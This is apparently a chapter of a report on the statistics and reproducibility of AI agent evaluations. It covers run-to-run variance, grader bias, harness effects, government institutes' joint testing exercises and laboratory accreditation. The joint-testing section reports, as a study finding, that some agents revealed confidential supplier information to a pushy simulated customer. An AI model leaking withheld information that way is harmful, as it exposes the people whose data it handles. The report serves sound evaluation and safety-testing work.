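*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Comparisons of coding agents commonly show improvements of 2 or 3 points, which chance alone could produce.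 The faulty tests that OpenAI found in this benchmark hardly weaken the result, because every run contained the same faults.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that these figures are not universal and that evaluators should estimate the spread in their own setting. Other experiments support this. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on a self-hosted setup gave a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point index. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much agents can speed up programs, three runs each of two agents gave standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Three runs are too few to show which agent has the more consistent scores, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

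A model's total score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user in AgentLens, GLM-5.1 passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in the first of three runs and 0.10 in the last, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. An evaluator who ran the task once could have ranked either model far above the other. Dangerous-capability evaluations with a few long tasks face the same risk.

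### Hard tasks or an inconsistent model

A model with a 50% pass rate may solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or may have an even chance of solving each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic from psychology and medicine. The ICC is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance, so it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

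In the study, models attempted each question 64 times. The questions came from GAIA, whose tasks require web browsing and reasoning over several steps, and from FRAMES, where the model must combine facts from several documents. The study used all 165 questions in GAIA's validation set but only 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions. The last column below is calculated from the study's variances, assuming that results on different questions are independent.

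| Questions | Model, with web search | Average score | ICC | Standard deviation of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 3.8 points |
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 3.2 points |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 2.7 points |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 2.7 points |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 4.1 points |
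| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 6.0 points |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 3.5 points |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 4.2 points |

It seems too strong to claim, as Mustahsan and colleagues do, that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) also improves. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 has twice GPT-4o's ICC, yet its score varies more from run to run, because chance affects a pass rate near 50% more than one near zero. The ICC also depends on how varied the tasks are. A laboratory should therefore also report the variance within tasks, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend.

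The ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. With only two attempts, GPT-4o's estimated ICC on the hardest level was 0.43 instead of 0.30, so a short experiment can make a model look more consistent than it is. Answers that took more than 120 seconds were counted as wrong, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from slow connections.

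### Identical requests, different answers

Answers vary even at temperature zero, when a model should always choose the most probable word, because providers process requests in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the total. If two words are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

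Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They ran every task five times at temperature zero. If a model passes a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is:

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score equals 1 if the model always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. A model that passes four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, so differences between those models' five runs also reflect ordinary random word choice.

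Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use a language model to judge partly finished arithmetic solutions. They set the required reliability in advance, and the model failed both main tests. In the first, it ranked groups of four candidate solutions twice, and the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, against a required 0.90. Much of this failure came from the choice of problems, because in about 84% of the groups the four candidates were all right or all wrong, which left little to rank.

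The second failure is more relevant to other evaluators. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests to rank ten candidates, waited at least 24 hours, and resent them unchanged. The judge returned the same ranking 78 times, but 99 were required. It chose the same top candidate 95 times, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings agreed. A laboratory that needs only a pass or fail from its grader would probably see fewer changes than one that needs an exact order of ten.

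In a follow-up, the median agreement between two rounds was 80.5% when they were run on the same day and 80.0% when they were run on different days, so the delay did not explain the disagreement. Four providers had median rates between 74% and 88%. One of them returned the same identifier for its deployed system throughout, but its rankings agreed only 88% of the time. Recording a model's identifier is necessary for an evidence trail, but it does not guarantee that a repeat will give the same answer.

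Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge on their own server, with software designed to make results independent of batch size. Of the well-formed rankings, 1.3% disagreed when the server was otherwise idle and 10.8% disagreed when eight other streams of requests were running. They tested only one model on one server, but a laboratory that uses a frozen open-weight model as a reference should control the load on its machines and do its own repeatability checks.

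A busy provider can also lower a score directly. *Terminal-Bench-2* gives an agent a fixed time for each task, and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes how slow responses and repeated requests use up that time. A laboratory cannot make a remote service faster, but it can record these delays and run fewer attempts at once.

### Prompts, surroundings and harnesses

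Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions on purpose. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well, but some were sensitive to rewording. The sensitivity measure divides the score after the change by the original score and caps the result at 1, so it does not show when a rewording improves the score. Rewordings that improve the score matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker would keep the wording that worked.

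Some tests include a second language model that plays a customer. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. A laboratory that updates its simulated customer between two tests could mistake the effect of the update for a change in the agent.

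To find out how much the harness matters, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 existing attempts on 22 benchmarks. Few of these were exact repeats, so they could not isolate run-to-run variation. They instead estimated how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_IM²/*n*_i + σ_MA²/*n*_a + σ_e²/(*n*_i*n*_a))

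Here σ_M² is the variance from lasting differences between models, and *n*_i and *n*_a are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Variance also arises because some models do unusually well on particular tasks (σ_IM²) or in particular harnesses (σ_MA²), and σ_e² is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third, because a model that suits a harness keeps that advantage on every task.

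Across nine of the benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest gain from adding tasks on any benchmark would be about 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and reach a reliability of 0.71, while running the full set costs more than $47,000. This approach helps someone who wants to rank models on general ability, but it would not help Fenwick measure how often a model breaks into servers, because web-shopping and chemistry tasks don't test that.

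Most of these benchmarks had been run with only two or three harnesses, so the estimates of harness effects are rough. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between rankings from different harnesses was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. The scores were less reliable than the rankings, and a release threshold depends on a score. Fenwick should either limit its claim to one model in one named harness or test the model in several.

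### Errors in the grader

To measure how much of the variation came from the judge, *Accelerate Bench* judged finished programs again without rerunning the agents. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which accounts for roughly a third of the run-to-run variance for one agent and an eighth for the other. In *AgentLens*, too, most of the variation came from whether the agent completed the task, and little came from the judge's scores.

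A grader's consistent errors are harder to detect. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes them by two rates: how often the grader accepts a correct response, and how often it rejects a wrong one. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 42%, and Fenwick's grader accepts 95% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. The reported pass rate will be:

0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 0.10 = 45.7%

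If Fenwick has measured the grader's error rates on human-labelled responses, it can undo the bias:

(0.457 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 42%

The denominator, 0.85, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. The correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model also has a true rate of 42%, but writes more plausible wrong answers, and the grader accepts 20% of them. The grader then reports 51.5%, and correcting this with its error rates on the first model gives 48.8%, so every rerun would be about 7 points too high.

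Fiedler found such differences in real data. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. In the worst case, using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. The size of the effect may differ in other evaluations, because both models were small and the problem was much less severe on mathematics questions. Even so, a laboratory should have people label a sample of responses from each new model. If the laboratory has access to the model for only a few days, it may have to recruit those people before the test begins.

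### What the laboratory controls

A laboratory that tests a remote model can control most of its method but little of the service that runs the model.

| Source of variation | What the laboratory controls | What the developer or provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random word choice | The number of attempts, and the temperature if the service allows it | Whether users can set the temperature |
| Hardware and batching | Only models on its own computers | Chips, batch sizes and inference software |
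| Speed of the service | Time limits, simultaneous attempts and a log of delays | Capacity and rate limits |
| Prompt | The wording of the task and instructions | Any hidden system prompt |
| Harness | Its own harness, and whether to use a second | Updates to a harness that the developer supplies |
| Surroundings | Isolated servers and stored copies of web pages | Built-in tools such as web search |
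| Grader | The rubric, the choice of grader and checks by people | Updates to a grader that it hosts |

For the items in the right-hand column, the laboratory can ask for a written statement, measure the combined effect through repeated runs, and say in the report what it could not control. A developer that wants a repeatable result could reserve computers for the test so that other customers' traffic doesn't affect it.

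### What an error bar covers

Repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives formulas for uncertainty, and Mustahsan and colleagues cite it for the advice to average each task's attempts before calculating the variance between tasks.

In their GAIA data, GPT-4o scored 22.7% on the easiest level, from 3,392 attempts at 53 questions. Treating all the attempts as independent would give a 95% range of ±1.4 points. The published range is ±8.7 points because it treats the 53 questions as a sample from a larger set. For a claim about those 53 questions alone, the range would be about ±0.9 points.

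*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the questions that could have been in that set. It compares statistical methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that the common method, which divides the standard deviation across questions by the square root of their number, gives a valid range for generalized accuracy but too wide a range for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even though the evidence does not show that they would differ on similar questions.

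Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives narrower ranges for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. A laboratory can also use it to decide whether to add questions or repeat the same ones more times. For example, AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. Results varied more from question to question in the set about data in small tables, so a laboratory would gain more from adding questions there. In the set about whether arguments are logically valid, models were less consistent on the same question, so extra attempts would be more useful.

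### How many runs and tasks

The number of runs depends on which claim the laboratory wants to make. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *T* the attempts at each, σ_b² the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance within them. The variance of the average score is:

- for the fixed task set, σ_w²/(*nT*);
- for similar tasks in general, σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*).

On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5's scores had a variance of about 0.16 between tasks and 0.09 between attempts at the same task, and its average score was close to Fenwick's 42%. If scores on Fenwick's 40 servers varied by the same amounts, five attempts at each server would give a 95% range of about 38% to 46% for those servers and 29% to 55% for similar servers in general. Only the first range is entirely below a threshold of 50%, and neither accounts for differences between laboratories.

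To estimate the model's score on similar servers to within 10 points, Fenwick would need about 70 servers with five attempts at each, or 96 servers with one attempt at each. The second plan takes 96 attempts instead of 350. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of attempts, using more tasks always gives a smaller error. But new servers may cost far more than extra attempts, and with only one attempt at each server, Fenwick cannot measure how consistent the model is.

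A reasonable rule for a report has four steps:

1. Run a pilot with at least five attempts at each of a varied sample of tasks, and estimate both variances. Zhu and Zhang calculate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have shown in advance that their judge could not pass.
2. State whether the claim concerns the fixed task set or similar tasks, and choose the widest acceptable range before the main test.
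3. Use the matching formula to set the number of tasks and attempts. Add tasks first if the claim is general, and add attempts when the supply of tasks runs out.
4. Report *n*, *T*, both variances and the range, and keep every attempt in the calculation.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more runs than most evaluators make. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, evaluators need about nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points on the same tasks. If the standard deviation is 3 points, they need about 35. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times and each of 15 modified versions once, assuming that the changes did not affect the noise. This saves money, but three total scores give a poor estimate of the noise. The results on individual tasks contain much more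 information about it, provided that no outage affected a whole run.

The formulas don't work when a model fails every attempt, because both variances are then zero. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 40 servers, Fenwick can say with 95% confidence only that the model would solve fewer than about 7% of similar servers within five attempts. More attempts at the same 40 servers would not lower the 7% limit.

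### Stable and wrong

Caban cites a review of agent benchmarks in which agents that do nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Such agents give the same result every time, so a laboratory could repeat the test a thousand times and report a tiny error bar, even though the score would not measure the ability to book flights.

Consistency statistics may not reveal faults of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models were much more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, but their consistency did not reliably improve. An evaluator would therefore not have detected the errors from a low consistency score.

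Agreement among graders has the same weakness. Caban proposes that graders whose scores decide whether a system is deployed should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, but graders could meet this threshold by sharing a mistake. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation he surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement beyond chance. He chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the proportion does not describe the whole field.

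When a single team reruns an evaluation, it brings the same instructions, interpretation of the rubric and skill at elicitation to each run, so the reruns can't measure the laboratory effect. Changing the harness, as Bjarnason and colleagues did, shows part of that effect, but the same people still choose the harnesses and decide when each works well enough. Measuring the rest requires separate organisations to test the same model.

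## Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have published four joint exercises since November 2024, which are the closest thing to an interlaboratory comparison of AI evaluations. The International Network ran three of them, and the Singapore and Korean institutes ran the fourth. The participants wanted to improve their methods rather than grade one another, and none of the exercises was a proficiency test. In two of them, readers can compare scores from different institutes.

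### Three institutes and one open model

The first exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The scores come from the pilot report of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called.

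| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | Instructions on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's response in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After Singapore updated its result, all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

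The institutes set up the same test separately, so this was an independent re-implementation. A second laboratory could have found the extraction problem just by re-scoring Singapore's transcripts. The transcripts would also show whether the length limit cut answers short, but only a new run could show how the model would have finished them.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because teams that can see each other's scores tend to search for errors only until the scores match. After the update, the two institutes that used identical examples had scores 0.2 points apart, and the UK's score was at least 1.4 points below both. The UK's different examples may explain this gap, but that is not confirmed in the pilot report.

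On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much the results would change, and the US institute spent extra time improving its prompt. Its result was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. Neither institute gave the model examples, so the gap probably comes from the reasoning step and more detailed instructions in the US prompt. Debugging would not remove the gap, because it is a difference in elicitation.

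The pilot report does not define its ± figures, but on GSM8K they match one standard error for the 1,319 questions in the benchmark's test set. If they are standard errors on SQuAD2.0 as well, the expanded uncertainties there are 0.8 points for the UK and 0.6 for the US. With the US result as the reference, the UK's E_n score would be:

(73.3 − 82.7) / √(0.8² + 0.6²) = −9.4

That is far outside the passing range, although the UK had made no mistake. The stated ranges account for the uncertainty from the limited number of questions but not from the choice of prompt, which had a much larger effect.

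The pilot also used two software platforms, Inspect from the UK institute and Moonshot, which Singapore used again in later exercises. The Network wanted to learn how to make such tools work together. It published no scores by platform, so readers cannot tell whether the choice of platform affected the results. Only the US ran a third benchmark, which covered 14 languages, so there are no other results to compare with its own.

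### Ten languages, mostly in one laboratory

The Network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Its members tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They translated or checked questions in ten languages about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore put the questions to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A language model graded the responses, then members graded them by hand in the languages they knew best.

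For most languages, the joint test consisted of re-scoring one laboratory's transcripts. Australia and Japan also re-ran the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. The summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) mentions these runs but gives no scores for them.

The re-scoring exposed problems with the automated grader, which disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The rate was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%. But different people reviewed different languages, and the Network acknowledged that reviewers could reasonably disagree even within a language. The high Japanese rate could therefore mean that the grader was poor at Japanese or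 that the Japanese reviewers were strict. Several institutes would have to grade the same responses to separate the two explanations.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, in which only the UK ran the model. The UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on an internal benchmark from France. Other members then studied the transcripts in Inspect. The French benchmark is a useful precedent because France gave its own test materials to another government to run. However, there is no documented French run to compare with the UK's result.

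The Network concluded that agreeing on prompts and software at the start had saved time compared with the pilot. It probably had, but it also removed the differences that participants had learned most from in the pilot, such as a difference in prompts that changed scores by nine points.

### The same code in three places

In July 2025, institutes from eight countries and the European Union took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands.

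In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore again ran the main test. It gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the other institutes re-scored the transcripts. Model A handled 46% of tasks safely on average, and Model B 23%. One automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. For example, both graders classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

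The human reviewers also handled unclear cases differently. Some insisted on a pass or a fail, while others marked the case as impossible to assess, and such choices can change a score. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1% in the chapter from Canada's institute and 60% in the chapter from France's. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it would arise if France's institute had excluded about eight unclear tasks from the total and Canada's had counted them.

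France and Korea also ran tests in this strand, but they changed the test rather than repeating it. France used a different model and rewrote the grader's instructions, while Korea varied the model's temperature and size.

The cybersecurity strand came closer to an interlaboratory comparison. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 challenges of the Intercode benchmark. For the baseline, they agreed on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. They also shared the Cybench code, which came from CAISI, although the United States did not take part. The exercise was a re-run, the second of the four levels of reproduction.

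The baseline could have given a direct estimate of how much three laboratories differ when they run identical code. But the main analysis reports scores by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute. Its statistical model includes terms for the temperature, token limit, tools and prompts, but none for the institute. Adding one would help only with the baseline, because each institute varied different settings after that. If Australia's scores had dropped after it changed a setting that no other institute changed, either the setting or the laboratory could have caused the drop.

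In this strand, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. This is probably because Model F's other settings excluded improbable words and Model E's did not, so the same temperature allowed different amounts of randomness. A written method therefore needs to list all the sampling settings. The list of key findings at the end of the strand swaps the two models, attributing the decline to Model F. Readers can spot this error only by checking the list against the detailed analysis.

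Transcripts also revealed faults in the tasks. The instructions for one Intercode challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file they needed, and both models failed every attempt. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the percentages do not measure how many points the models lost. Any other institute that ran the same code would have had the same misnamed file.

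### Two environments for the same scenarios

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports on an exercise designed to avoid this weakness. The Singapore and Korean institutes agreed on the scenarios, the scoring criteria and the general design of the agent, but each built its own test environment to see whether using different environments would change the findings.

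Each institute contributed six scenarios in which an agent does ordinary office or personal work, such as handling a refund or booking a flight. The agent comes across passwords, customer records or internal notes that it should not pass on, but nobody attacks it. Each institute ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for a total of 720 runs.

Singapore and Korea used the same language model, Model D, to play the user and to grade the transcripts, but the rest of their set-ups differed. Singapore used its own software, while Korea built on Inspect. Singapore simulated some tools that Korea connected to live services. The simulated user talked directly to the agent in Singapore's tests, but in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. Singapore stopped each run after 60 steps, and Korea after 150 messages.

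The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent met every correctness and safety criterion. Baek and colleagues left out runs that reached the limit, but the fourth column, calculated from their counts, treats those runs as failures.

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's result | Singapore's result with unfinished runs as failures | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
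| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by no more than 5 points, which is less than chance alone would normally produce with about 60 runs on each side. On Korea's scenarios, part of the remaining gap comes from the rule for unfinished runs. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs, and Korea excluded none. The rule has a larger effect on correctness alone. Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's, but Singapore's figure falls to 56.7% if its eight unfinished Model C runs count as failures. Korea may have scored similar breakdowns as ordinary failures. The agent met no correctness criterion in 15 of Korea's runs with Models B and C on these scenarios, which never happened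 in the runs that Singapore counted.

The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the institutes are 23 points apart. Every run finished, and the model was almost perfectly safe in both environments. The whole gap is in correctness, with 35 of 60 runs fully correct in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. If the runs are independent, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors. Among six comparisons, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 20, so it is probably real.

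Baek and colleagues do not identify a cause, and their design could not have isolated one, because the software, the tools and the simulated user all differed at once. The simulated user may have contributed. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, it began acting as the assistant, though this did not seem to affect the scores. To find the cause, the institutes could swap one component at a time, for example by running Korea's simulated user in Singapore's environment.

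The grader, Model D, may also have contributed. People checked a tenth of the transcripts and agreed with it on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. But each scenario had 5 to 15 criteria, and one wrong decision can change the verdict on a whole run. In Singapore's sample, agreement on whole runs was only 91.7%.

Pooling the six pairs gives a rough standard deviation between the institutes of 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on how much of the variation is run error. This is a little below the 7.5 points in the example with four fictional laboratories. Nearly all of the estimated variation comes from Model B's results on Singapore's scenarios, and two institutes are far too few for a reliable estimate.

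Some of the detailed findings were consistent across the two environments. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer demands a supplier's name and price. In both environments, Models A and C did the rest of the task almost perfectly but often revealed information they should have withheld, while Model B met every safety criterion. This agreement is more convincing than agreement between two runs of the same code would be. The ranking of the models was less consistent. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A met the most in Korea's.

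The study independently re-implemented everything except the grader, the criteria and the model behind the simulated user. If Model D consistently misread a criterion, both institutes' results would have contained the same error.

Re-scoring would also have revealed an error in the published table. The table says Model A met 80.0% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, but the count beside that figure is 242 out of 284, or 85.2%. Correcting the figure reduces the gap between the institutes on this measure from 7.7 percentage points to 2.5.

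Both institutes accessed Models A and B, which are closed, over the internet, so the study also provides published pairs of results on the same closed models. But neither Baek and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues name the models, so a third laboratory cannot repeat either test on them without asking the institutes which ones they used. The Network's first two exercises were better in this respect because each named Llama-3.1 405B or Mistral Large.

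### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A list of ten participating institutes can give the impression of ten independent results. Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the Network's three exercises, which gave 29 records of one institute in one exercise. Adding up their tables gives the following division of work:

- in 12 records, the institute led the exercise or designed new parts of it, and also ran models;
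- in two, it designed new parts but has no documented run (France in February 2025 and Kenya in July 2025);
- in one, it ran models without a documented design role (the EU AI Office in July 2025);
- in seven, it translated, annotated or helped with the analysis;
- in the other seven, all from the pilot, the published report does not describe its role.

Institutes ran models in 13 of the 29 records, and in six of those they ran extra tests or variations rather than the main test. Only the Singapore and UK institutes ran models in all three exercises.

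Adan and colleagues call the EU AI Office's position "execution without design". Running a test that others designed can show that the instructions are complete enough for outsiders to follow. But it is weak evidence that the test is good because, like any re-run, it repeats the designers' mistakes. An institute that did not help design the test may also find it harder to recognise a suspicious result.

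Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could correct the grading of Kiswahili responses afterwards, but the published records do not show that Kenya could have rerun the test with a better grader.

Money alone does not explain this, since Canada has no documented runs either. Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes may have divided the work by choice, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of others. Specialisation is a sensible way to finish a large study but a poor way to measure reproducibility, because translation and annotation contribute skill to one set of runs without producing a second set for comparison.

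### How far this is from a proficiency test

None of the four exercises had an assigned value, so when institutes disagreed, nobody could tell whose result was closer to correct. The exercises also had no pass criterion set in advance. Singapore and Korea reported "variance" in their scores but had not decided how much would be acceptable. After the pilot, the Network discussed one remedy, which was to register the method before the test begins.

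There were also too few participants for reliable scoring, with at most three institutes running the same test. In the pilot, the three original GSM8K results had a mean of 93.7% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Singapore's 89.9% therefore has a z score of −1.1, which would not prompt an investigation, even though the institutes later found problems that accounted for about 6 points.

No participant received a blind sample. Organisers of other proficiency tests can send a laboratory the same material twice under different labels and check whether the laboratory reports the same result. An organiser of an AI comparison could do the same by hosting an open-weight model under two names. It could also host a slightly weakened copy to see which laboratories notice.

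Few of the tasks were secret. The pilot and the July cybersecurity strand used public benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training. The Singapore and Korean scenarios were new, but the published study describes them in detail and gives the full criteria for two of them, so they are now less useful for later tests. The French benchmark was the only internal one, and only one institute is documented as having run it.

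None of the exercises reached the most demanding level of reproduction, in which a second laboratory tests the same capability with its own tasks. Singapore and Korea each wrote half of the scenarios, but they chose different kinds of work, so the two halves do not measure the same thing.

The Network could turn its pilot into a small proficiency test without much new work. Llama-3.1 405B is still a fixed set of weights, and three institutes have already found and removed one source of disagreement. An organiser could write new tasks, obtain a reference score from an expert laboratory and set the acceptable difference. Members would submit their results before seeing anyone else's. Joint debugging would still be worthwhile, but only after the scores were final, so that the first results stayed on record. According to Adan and colleagues, the Network had published no further joint exercise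 by October 2026.

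## How other fields accredit laboratories that test secret or dangerous things

Laboratories that look for traces of chemical weapons regularly take tests with known answers and a fixed pass mark. The institutes' joint exercises had neither. Laboratories that test security software work under accreditation rules written for products with no physical unit. A forensic laboratory in Houston slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. An accreditation body for AI evaluations could borrow from each scheme, but in all of them whoever sets the test knows the right answer beforehand, and this is rarely the case when the test is of an AI model.

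### Security software

The laboratories most similar to AI evaluators are probably those that test IT security products. They examine both software and hardware, and their clients entrust them with trade secrets. Some evaluate products such as firewalls against the Common Criteria, an international set of specifications also published as ISO/IEC 15408. Others test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. ISO/IEC 23532 adapts ISO/IEC 17025 to this work, with one part for each kind of testing.

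In the United States, NIST accredits these laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which issues a handbook for each field. According to Continuum GRC's *ISO 17025 and Requirements for Security Labs and Testing*, Handbook 150-20 covers the Common Criteria. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) is the handbook for cryptographic laboratories. A cryptographic laboratory tests a module, then a separate validation programme, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether the module passes.

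A test of encryption software has no calibration chain, so Moore and colleagues use "traceability" to mean that the test tool must be traceable to the written standard, with each test case tied to a particular requirement. This differs from both metrological traceability and an evidence trail. Fenwick, the fictional laboratory with the 40 servers, could do something similar by recording which part of its claim each server tests, and so notice any server that tests none of it. But the method depends on good requirements, such as those in the cryptographic standards, which specify what a correct module does. No comparable standard specifies what makes a model dangerous.

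The handbook requires reports to contain everything needed to repeat the test and get consistent results. The laboratory and the vendor must also agree in writing on what belongs to the product and what belongs to its environment. An AI laboratory could use such an agreement to settle in advance whether the developer's filters are part of the model under test. The handbook also requires a laboratory that departs from the method to get the vendor's approval and tell the validation programme, which may use the departure to improve the method for everyone.

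Much of the agreement between cryptographic laboratories probably comes from shared tools, which the validation programme supplies and laboratories may not alter. This works well for checking whether a module conforms to a standard. A compulsory harness would suit AI evaluations less well, because any error in it would affect every laboratory's results.

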